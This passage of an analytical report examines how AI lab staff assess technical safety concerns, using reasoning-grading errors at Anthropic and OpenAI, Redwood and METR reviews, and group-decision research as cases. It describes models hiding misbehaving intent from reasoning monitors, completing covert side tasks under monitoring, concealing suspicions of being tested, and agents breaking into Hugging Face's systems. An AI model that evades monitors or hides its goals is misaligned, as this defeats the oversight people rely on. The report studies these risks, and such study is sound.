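The committees did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

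Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of this was personal opinion. They split the score that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i* into three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here *f* is the quality on which reviewers agree, *b* is how generous or harsh a reviewer is, and *ε* is that reviewer's own view of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, reviewers' individual opinions made up 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation.

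The rate of disagreement doesn't seem to have changed much since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, applied a statistical model to nine years of public scores from another large conference, ICLR, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The true figure may be a little higher, because when Huang tested the model on the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision.

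These percentages don't carry over directly to safety concerns. A conference chooses papers partly for novelty and interest, which are matters of taste, whereas a safety concern usually has a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. Many of the splits were also mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the split papers about them, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement, 45% stood by their own committee, and 7% said the other committee was right. Colleagues at a lab can also collect more data, which reviewers rarely can.

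The reviewers in the experiments had the full text, written criteria, a ten-point scale and decades of accepted papers for comparison, which is much more than anyone has for judging a new kind of safety concern. Even so, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. In two cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was "fatal", which is very close to the position of the two engineers.

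The nearest parallel to raising a safety concern is flagging a paper for ethics review. Reviewers in 2021 could do this, and the organisers knew that many were unsure which papers deserved it. Among the duplicated papers, one committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags weren't meaningless. Still, 39 of the 42 flagged papers would have had no ethics review if only the other committee had read them. The numbers are small, and the flags covered things like privacy and consent. But people who raise safety concerns are also flagging something rare under vague rules, so I expect the overlap between two sensible colleagues to be closer to this than to the 77% agreement on papers as a whole.

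If a lab wrote down in advance which results would count as alarming, its staff would agree more often, but they could still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted papers based only on the length of their reference lists.

### Permission to look

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had restricted what its own staff could know. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the report. OpenAI compartmentalised projects through "tenting", which restricted access to a project's code and data and even restricted conversations about it. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* recounts that during work on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, staff could discuss it in shared office space only if they had clearance for it.

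One source told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI had since begun giving people access to the particular things they needed. The rules had also made it harder for teams to work together. French-Owen gave a consistent account under his own name. Gizmodo reports that he described separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, and that he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it internally.

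An employee without access to a confidential project can't examine the evidence for a concern about it. It may also be impossible to consult them, because describing the problem would reveal the project. The person with the concern can then consult only people who have access, most of whom helped build the system.

Labs have good reasons for secrecy, and it would be reckless to let every curious employee see everything. American authorities had warned start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, and McKay notes that a thief can use a stolen algorithm almost immediately. Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because whoever steals a model's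 weights can remove its safeguards.

Tenting, or hiding a project from colleagues, limits what a dishonest employee can take. It does little to prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, because anyone who can use the product can collect its outputs. OpenAI reportedly sped up its measures after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation. But OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wasn't responding to any single incident, according to Design & Reuse, so the insider threat may have been the main reason.

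Security has become more pressing since then. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An article on the website of Representative Lieu's office describes OpenAI's stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments and more monitoring. These controls are meant to contain the model and needn't stop a colleague from reading the results.

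### Work that nobody wrote by hand

Engineers at AI labs now learn less about how a system works by building it, because they hand much of the building to AI. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025).

Claude had widened the range of work people could do. Server engineers were building user interfaces, and almost half of the security team's Claude Code use was for understanding code. This should help a colleague check a concern, because a model can now explain training code the colleague has never seen.

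But some employees worried that they were learning less. Engineers who track down a fault by hand come to understand the system by reading a lot of irrelevant code, which they skip when they ask Claude to find the fault. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because checking Claude's work takes the skills that people may lose by relying on it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

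The staff disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that exploring ideas faster had improved their learning, and another admitted that their skills were weakening but expected to recover them if needed. About half reported no change in how they worked with their team, but one employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer missed being asked questions by junior people. Where colleagues do ask each other fewer questions, they presumably know less about each other's projects and so can help less when one of them has a concern.

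These findings are all self-reported. People gave their answers to their employer and not anonymously, and keen users of Claude were probably more likely to take part. At the time, more than half of the staff felt they could completely hand over at most a fifth of their work. The models have improved a great deal since, so the share of work they can hand over is probably higher now.

How much of the output people still read is harder to establish. Anthropic measured how much its staff delegated, not how much of the output they read. The clearest sign from 2026 comes from the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated it, couldn't determine why many of the AI agents involved had stopped running, according to Fortune (2026). They thought OpenAI had probably shut down the tests without realising what the agents were doing. If so, the people in charge of the tests had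 access to the evidence and the skill to understand it, but hadn't looked. One incident can't show how common that is, but a lab could find out by choosing recent changes to its training code at random and asking the engineers responsible to explain them without help.

### More staff or more access?

Hiring and access solve different parts of the problem.

| Obstacle | Would more specialists help? | Would more access help? |
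|---|---|---|
| Wrong speciality | Yes, though training them takes time | No |
| Knowledge of one particular run | Only if they take part in the run | Partly, through logs, old messages and the people who were there |
| No precedent | Hardly; it adds opinions | Partly, if staff can see how earlier concerns turned out |
| Compartmentalisation | No | Yes |
| Unread AI work | Yes, if the lab gives them time to read | Only where the records are restricted |

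A lab might have 20 people in the right speciality, five of whom can see a secret project because they work on it. If the lab hires another 20 but still gives access only to people who work on the project, it will have 40 specialists and still none who can see the project without being involved in it. It would do better to give access to two of the original 20 who don't work on the project. If 50 people already know about it, adding two increases the number who could leak it by 4%.

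The security team could fairly object that the lab would probably want the same two people to review several projects, and a spy would much rather recruit someone who can see ten projects than someone who can see one.

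## What did it take to judge one highly technical concern?

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let graders read a model's chain of thought while scoring it. A month later OpenAI disclosed a similar error. A good software engineer could probably have found either one. Working out whether the errors had done any harm was much harder, and the outside specialists who tried could only partly answer the question, even with OpenAI's help.

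### What the labs disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the error affected about 8% of the attempts Claude Mythos Preview made during reinforcement learning. The affected attempts were all in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science, engineering and maths problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

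Anthropic had already reported a much smaller error of this kind in Opus 4.6. That error exposed less than 0.01% of attempts, most of them near the end of training. Before that, according to Redwood Research's critique of the company, graders had seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to prevent this.

OpenAI found its error by building a system that detects when graders can see the reasoning, then running it on past training. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report, says the error affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

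Anthropic did not think its errors made Mythos Preview significantly more dangerous. But it conceded that this standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

### Why specialists worry and an engineer might not

The worry comes from an experiment reported in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). When researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

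In 2026 the graders were supposed to score something other than the reasoning, which they were shown by mistake. Nobody was trying to penalise the reasoning, and an engineer could reasonably guess that it didn't affect the scores.

A reader of Redwood Research's critique argued that the error was sloppy but harmless. In computer use, office work and science problems, a grader checks whether the model completed the task, and the model's thinking doesn't affect the score.

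Others replied that an AI grader's instructions may well include some of the lab's general rules of conduct, and that such a grader would mark down a model for saying it meant to break them. Even a grader told to judge only the result would tend to penalise a model for writing that it was about to cheat.

Anthropic's account partly supports the second view. In some cases the faulty code passed the reasoning to preference models, which are AI models trained to score answers the way people would. The reasoning may affect a preference model's score, whereas simple answer-checking code ignores it. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 8% involved preference models, so the share of attempts in which the reasoning could have changed the score may be well below 8%.

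An engineer could also say that Anthropic never relied much on models' written reasoning. The company has little confidence that any frontier model's is complete, and Redwood accepts that Anthropic's claims about risk don't depend heavily on such reasoning.

Specialists still care, because safety staff use a model's reasoning both to catch it in a harmful act and to learn what it is inclined to do before it acts. Redwood's reviewer thought OpenAI's error mainly threatened the second use. A model that had learned not to mention a bad goal would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out. But the lab could miss early evidence that something was wrong, and might then train the next model partly on this one's output.

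### How hard was the fault to find?

Redwood thinks that someone who inspected 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would probably have caught the 8% fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is:

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

For Anthropic's larger error this is 0.92 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.02%. The same formula gives very different results for the other two errors:

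| Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | About 200 |
| 0.01% (the earlier error in Opus 4.6) | 99% | About 30,000 |

The samples have to be random. An engineer who looked only at programming tasks could have read thousands of them without seeing the 8% fault, because it never occurred there.

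The inspector also has to know that graders aren't supposed to see the reasoning. Redwood's estimate was conditional on this, and Redwood suspected that some of Anthropic's staff had not understood it. If an inspector focused on other things noticed only one exposed attempt in ten, they would have a 45% chance of missing the 8% fault in 100 samples.

Catching the smallest error would have required a different approach. Redwood suggests concentrating some inspections on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the exposed attempts had been in the last 1% of training, as many as one in 100 attempts there would have been faulty. A sample of 100 attempts from that part would then have missed the fault 37% of the time, compared with 99% for a sample of 100 from all of training.

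A computer can do much of this work. Redwood proposes taking random attempts, changing only the reasoning, and checking whether the score changes. One reader called this kind of error "a solved problem in software development", since programmers routinely write tests that run before any important release.

Redwood estimated that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It guessed, in what it called wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

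If that guess is right, Anthropic lacked someone whose job was to spend an afternoon on this, and that person wouldn't have needed to know anything about alignment.

### OpenAI's evidence that little had changed

After OpenAI found its own fault, it had to work out how it had affected the models. Redwood's review describes two main lines of evidence.

OpenAI checked whether seeing the reasoning had affected the graders' scores by comparing graders that could see it with "blind" graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions did. If the reasoning had strongly influenced the scores, they should have agreed less often.

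OpenAI also tested the models themselves with a monitorability score its researchers had developed earlier. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI then reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, a smaller part of the problem, and the score was unaffected. It didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer had no major objection to the monitorability score and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, but thought both measurements could miss a small effect. Suppose two blind graders with different instructions disagree on 3% of attempts. If seeing the reasoning changed the score in another 1%, the comparison wouldn't be sensitive enough to show it. To remove much of the noise, the reviewer suggested averaging the scores of several graders of each kind, with differently worded instructions, and comparing the difference between the averages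 with the normal spread of scores.

This is roughly what the evidence excludes and what it leaves open:

| Hypothesis | Does the evidence exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores a lot | Yes, because graders with and without the reasoning would have disagreed more |
| Training made the models' reasoning much less informative in general | Largely, because the monitorability score would have fallen |
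| In 1% of attempts, seeing the reasoning moved the score by one point out of ten | No, though the reviewer would expect any dangerous damage from this to lower the monitorability score |
| The model admitted to a bad goal in 0.1% of affected attempts, lost points for it and learned not to mention it | No, because the change is too rare and too specific for either measurement |

The last hypothesis worried the reviewer most. The bad goal in the example was power-seeking, which means gaining more control or resources than the task requires. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning such goals or had a similarly worrying effect, and thought OpenAI's evidence didn't reduce this particular concern.

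Overall, the reviewer estimated that the evidence had removed 80% of the worry that the error added about releasing the affected models. To use invented figures, if news of the error had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it back down to 1.2%. The 80% is a judgement, not a calculation, and another specialist could easily have said 60% or 95%.

### How much training was there?

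Weak pressure can add up, so the reviewer needed to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does in total, which it keeps secret, and how much is needed to change what a model writes in its reasoning.

In a footnote the reviewer guessed that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On that guess, the amounts would be:

| Part of the training | Share of the total | Tokens |
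|---|---|---|
| Grader could see the reasoning | 1.5% | 150 billion |
| Seeing it changed the score, if this happened in 1% of those attempts | 0.015% | 1.5 billion |
| Seeing it changed the score, if this happened in 0.1% of those attempts | 0.0015% | 150 million |

In the published review, the reviewer miscalculates the probability for the scenario in which the model admits to a bad goal, multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% and giving the answer as 1.5e-4, or 0.015%. The correct answer is 1.5e-5, ten times smaller. In the footnote, the reviewer correctly multiplies 1.5% by 1% to get 1.5e-4, and may have carried that result over by mistake.

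Anyone with a calculator can catch this error, including a board member who has never trained a model, but it is much harder to judge whether it matters. The reviewer argued that, even after scaling down by 1.5e-4, the affected training could plausibly exceed the amount used in almost any published research on how quickly monitorability declines. With the correct figure, the estimate of affected training is a tenth as large. Whether the argument still holds depends on the true size of OpenAI's training and on the details of that research, so the person who found the error would have to take it back to a specialist.

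The calculation also assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion. If the influence of the reasoning on the score is one ten-thousandth of the normal spread of scores, a million attempts should change the reasoning about as much as 100 attempts in which the reasoning alone determined the score. Simple theory predicts this when each adjustment to the model is small. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it but added that teams doing reinforcement learning at frontier labs probably know much more.

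OpenAI had partly addressed the problem without revealing the secret number. It ran experiments in which graders put pressure on the reasoning, and reported that all but one involved more affected attempts than any of the released models had. Properties of the reasoning such as how confident it sounded didn't change much. Outsiders can learn from this kind of comparison which number is bigger without learning either number, but they have to trust OpenAI's report.

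The reviewer found these experiments compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested. But a model might learn to drop a rare remark much faster, or much more slowly, than it learns to sound confident. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties more similar to the feared one.

OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario of the dropped admission was unlikely, but "could not share justification". They may have had good justification. If the model had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of its attempts, 10,000 attempts would contain about ten such remarks on average, and OpenAI's staff or their automated monitors may well have read enough to know. That search requires access to the transcripts but no special knowledge of monitorability. It might still miss something similar but less obvious.

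### Three ways to treat missing evidence

When the reviewer first read OpenAI's draft, it lacked information needed to evaluate some of the main claims. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. The draft still included statements that something was fine, based on evidence OpenAI didn't share. The reviewer described three ways to treat such gaps.

A reader who charitably assumes that the missing facts support OpenAI's conclusion will find the report very reasonable and think the error probably had a minimal effect on monitorability.

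A reader can instead judge OpenAI's case only on the claims it supports with evidence, which is closest to what the reviewer did. The case then looks a bit weaker, because the reader disregards the staff's opinion that the worrying scenario is unlikely.

Finally, a reader can assume the worst, that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade people that no damage had occurred. By this standard the report was "absolutely not convincing", and OpenAI would have had to share more information to convince such a reader.

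The same person reached these verdicts from the same report, so two equally expert reviewers could disagree completely because one trusts OpenAI and the other doesn't. A reviewer who gives only a conclusion hides this. It would be more useful to tell a board or a regulator that the report is fine if they believe the lab about two particular points, and to name those points.

The reviewer wasn't fully detached either. Redwood used the review to invite other frontier labs to ask for similar feedback, which gave it some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. But it still published the "absolutely not convincing" verdict.

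A lab can also be honest and wrong, and assuming bad faith is a clumsy way to allow for that. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. Two months later, it disclosed that the larger error had affected Opus 4.6. The April report repeats the sentence but adds the word "generally".

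In March 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had reaffirmed its commitment not to apply direct optimisation pressure to the reasoning of its frontier models. In April, Redwood's critique of Anthropic applauded OpenAI for "seemingly" keeping such pressure off the reasoning. Redwood cited how openly OpenAI's models described their intent to misbehave, and what it had heard about the efforts of people at OpenAI. OpenAI's disclosure came in May.

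A reader who assumed the worst would have been right to doubt all these statements, but probably for the wrong reason, since nothing here suggests that anyone was lying. OpenAI found its error by building a tool to look for it, and nobody could have found it by thinking carefully about the company's motives.

### Did the error change Anthropic's models?

Anthropic's error exposed a much larger share of attempts than OpenAI's, but Anthropic published less about the consequences. It wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing things down.

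Some of its test results look relevant. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. In attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The grading error doesn't clearly explain this increase, because Opus 4.6 was exposed to the same error and was among the earlier models that scored about 0%. Mythos Preview is also far more capable generally, which alone could explain the increase. On a second test of the same kind, Mythos Preview did about as well as its predecessor, and it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret in a long conversation.

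Another test replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. This is good evidence against coded reasoning in maths, but it's little help in detecting omissions, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

Models do leave things out of their written reasoning. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that examine a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this in its reasoning. This doesn't show that the grading error taught it to omit such suspicions, because a model might never have had the habit of writing them down.

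The best available comparison is between two later models. Readers of Redwood's critique pointed out that the error had also affected 7.8% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.7, but far fewer for its successor, Opus 4.8. One of them reported that the change made no significant difference to success on the hidden side task or to tests of monitorability. But Opus 4.8 had less control over what it wrote in its reasoning than any Anthropic model for some time, which is good for monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 described the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it went on to do, but noted a worrying tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded.

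This is mildly reassuring about the error, but the two models differ in other ways. Anthropic also starts training its models with transcripts from earlier ones, so Opus 4.8 could have picked up a habit from a model that the error had affected. The comparison would then make the error look less harmful than it was.

Something other than accidental grading may be the main influence on what models write. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat. One run used a standard penalty to discourage the model from drifting too far from its starting point, and the other didn't. The model's reasoning matched its behaviour only in the run without the penalty. This was a small follow-up experiment, but it suggests that a routine technical choice can also affect the reasoning.

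Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents aren't the main cause. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see, so training that improves how the answer looks may also change the private reasoning. Redwood makes a similar point in its review of OpenAI and warns activists and lab staff against putting too much effort into preventing this one kind of error.

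Outsiders can't easily separate these causes. METR (2026) wrote of OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are just learning to evade monitoring more successfully. Finding out takes deep access to the lab's internal systems.

Anthropic could run a better test with data it already has. One reader of Redwood Research's critique wondered whether the models' control over their reasoning differed between programming, which the error didn't affect, and the three kinds of task that it did. Control might differ between those tasks even without the error, so a fairer test would compare the gap in Opus 4.7 with the gap in Opus 4.8, where the error had mostly gone away. If the error mattered, the gap should be smaller in Opus 4.8. Whoever ran the test would need to know exactly which tasks had the error, and enough about reinforcement learning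 to rule out other changes between the two models as the cause.

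## How reliable is the verdict of a small group of insiders?

One reviewer assessed OpenAI's grading error for Redwood Research. A lab making an important decision about its own models can ask several people. They ought to do better than one person if each knows something the others don't, but psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s with fairly discouraging results.

### Facts that only one member knows

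Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. According to ratings collected beforehand, Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

Some groups read everything about all three. In the other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The four members could still put together the complete profile by comparing notes, and the researchers had warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

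| What each member read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| A part that favoured B | 25% | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| A part that favoured B for two members and C for the other two | 21% | 2 of 17 (12%) |

Talking didn't correct the false impression. Where everyone's reading favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after. Groups that began divided between B and C did no better, though Stasser and Titus had expected them to look at the evidence more thoroughly. All seven groups that found A when the information was divided among members had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

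Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Part of the explanation is that facts known to more people are more likely to come up. If each member mentions half of what they know, a fact known to all four has a 94% chance of coming up (1 − 0.5⁴), while a fact known to only one has a 50% chance. People also tend to remember and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer.

A lab could create a hidden profile by accident. Suppose four people meet to decide whether a model is safe to release, and all of them know that it passed the standard tests. One has also seen it switch off a logging tool. Another knows that a key test had a bug, a third knows that the team cut a test short, and the fourth knows that the model often correctly guesses that it is being tested. Each problem seems minor to the person who knows about it. If nobody mentions theirs, the four will discuss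 only the tests the model passed and agree that it passed them.

*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups that brought out more of what only one member knew made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. The share of the discussion spent on such facts was less strongly correlated with decision quality, at 0.25. A group can apparently spend much of a meeting on what everyone already knows and still decide well, as long as the facts known to only one member come out. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three choosing between two professors for a teaching award talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

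Nicholson and colleagues also review attempts to fix the problem. Groups shared information better and made better decisions when they were told which member knew what, or when they included a dissenting minority. It also helps if people keep their preferences to themselves at first. In one experiment, 61% of participants found the best option when they hadn't heard what others preferred, compared with 28% of those who had. Among groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded when they went through the facts first, compared with 7% when they began with their preferences.

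Larger groups did no better, and neither did groups that had to answer to an outside audience. This gives some reason to doubt that labs will reason better because they have to publish their conclusions. Devil's advocates improved decisions but caused personal friction. Nicholson and colleagues instead asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why. In a hiring task, groups that did this shared information better and made better choices.

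A group may fail even after its members share everything they know. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would do so, because members underrate facts that count against their first preference.

Unlike these students, lab employees can look things up, run another test and meet again the next day. They also know each other, which may help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify the suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had different clues.

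*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* proposed that groups may overlook fewer facts when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Finding a bug is that kind of task, but deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release feels more like a judgement. The students also had no manager in the room and no facts they were forbidden to mention. Within a team, lab staff probably pool information better than the students did, but perhaps no better across the boundaries of a secret project.

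### The survey of 16 employees

Labs set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that can do AI research might speed up the development of its successors so much that nobody could check them properly.

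Anthropic had automated tests meant to show when a model fell short of this threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have shown that it fell short. On another test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code run 300 times faster.

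Once the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

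Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It had reason to, because several had contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

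The system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, disclosed both the original answers and the follow-up. It called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". In its table of evidence, the report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and did not mention the five who had first answered differently.

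### What METR found

METR, the model-testing group, reviewed this part of the risk report and saw some unpublished material, including the survey questions. It learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people gave the model less than a 50% chance and one didn't say.

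In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it dropped its objection to it but kept the others. METR rated an objection "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest probability on offer was "under 50%" | Significant |
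| Staff may be bad at estimating what AI can do for their work | Significant |
| Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |

The first objection is probably the most damaging, because someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 had believed it was 40%, the result would have been unanimous and Anthropic would have had no warning. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write a number.

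Anthropic has a partial defence, because the report's conclusion was about a model that could fully automate research in a whole field, a much higher bar than the survey's. A 40% chance of replacing a junior researcher would mean a much lower chance of full automation, and an even lower chance of catastrophe. But METR pointed out that AI could be dangerous without full automation. If it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. It hadn't investigated that claim closely because it lacked expertise in some of them.

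METR doubted the estimates because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical of estimates from people who had spent little time with a model and had to guess what it could do with better tools. Anthropic had included staff who weren't heavy users, since heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. This made the sample more representative but probably also less well informed. Some respondents also based their answers on an unfinished version of the model.

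Staff were told at the start of the survey that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the higher safety level. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but following up with only one side can bias a result even without pressure. If the question confused a third of the participants, whatever their answer, then about four of the 11 who answered "unlikely" also misunderstood it, and some of them might have changed their answers in the other direction after a conversation. Anthropic could have checked this by contacting all 16, or five from each side.

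METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, in a review that Anthropic had the right to veto. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. But it had also tested the model itself, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shared unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence helpful but not sufficient on its own.

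Anthropic couldn't have known in February how months of public use would turn out. Its staff were probably right, but that is only weak evidence that the survey was reliable, because Anthropic had judged every earlier model to be below the threshold too. If those judgements were correct, someone who always answered "not yet" would also have had a perfect record, but would miss the first model to cross the threshold.

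### What 16 answers can establish

Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from its technical staff and taken the final count at face value. If a share *p* of all the staff disagreed with the verdict, the chance that none of them would be in the sample is:

$$P(\text{no dissenters}) = (1-p)^{16}$$

The chance that none of 16 people disagree falls to 5% when about 17% of the staff disagree. So a result of 0 out of 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about one in six of the staff disagreeing.

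The original answers give a very different result. Five out of 16 is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 59%, so anything from a small minority to a modest majority of the staff could have thought the model would probably meet the threshold within three months. Which result to believe depends on five private conversations.

Neither calculation fits perfectly, since Anthropic chose the sample deliberately. Even a random sample can miss the few people who have the decisive knowledge. If 2% of the technical staff had tested the model thoroughly enough to know what it could do, there would be a 72% chance that a random 16 included none of them. If one of them took part, a simple count would give that person one vote in 16. A survey can therefore be worse than a meeting, where that person would have a chance to tell the others.

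These percentages describe how many employees hold an opinion, but they don't limit how likely that opinion is to be wrong. Anthropic could survey its entire technical staff, find that nobody thinks the model meets the threshold, and still be mistaken because everyone overlooked the same thing.

Statisticians have a simple way to show how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of *n* people estimates the same quantity, all of them are equally accurate, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. Taking the average cancels out the errors that differ from person to person but not the part they have in common. The group is then worth this many independent judges:

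$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 16 people and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 16/5.5, or about 2.9.

| Correlation between errors | What 16 judges are worth | What 100 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and there seems to be no published measurement for lab staff. But their errors are very likely correlated to some degree, because they use the same tools, read the same internal messages and answered the same leading question. In the speed test, for example, Opus 4.6 achieved its 427-fold improvement with experimental scaffolding, but only 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffolding. If everyone in a survey had used only the standard scaffolding, they would all have underestimated the model for the same reason.

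METR recommended a larger sample, which would give a better estimate of staff opinion but do little to reduce errors that everyone shares. If the correlation between insiders' errors is 0.3, a panel of 16 is as accurate as 2.9 independent judges, and doubling it to 32 raises that to 3.1. Adding one outsider to the original 16 raises it to 3.9, if the outsider is as accurate as any one insider, makes errors unrelated to theirs, and gets about a quarter of the weight. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because an outsider with less access may well be less accurate and nobody's errors are completely unrelated.

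### Later decisions at Anthropic

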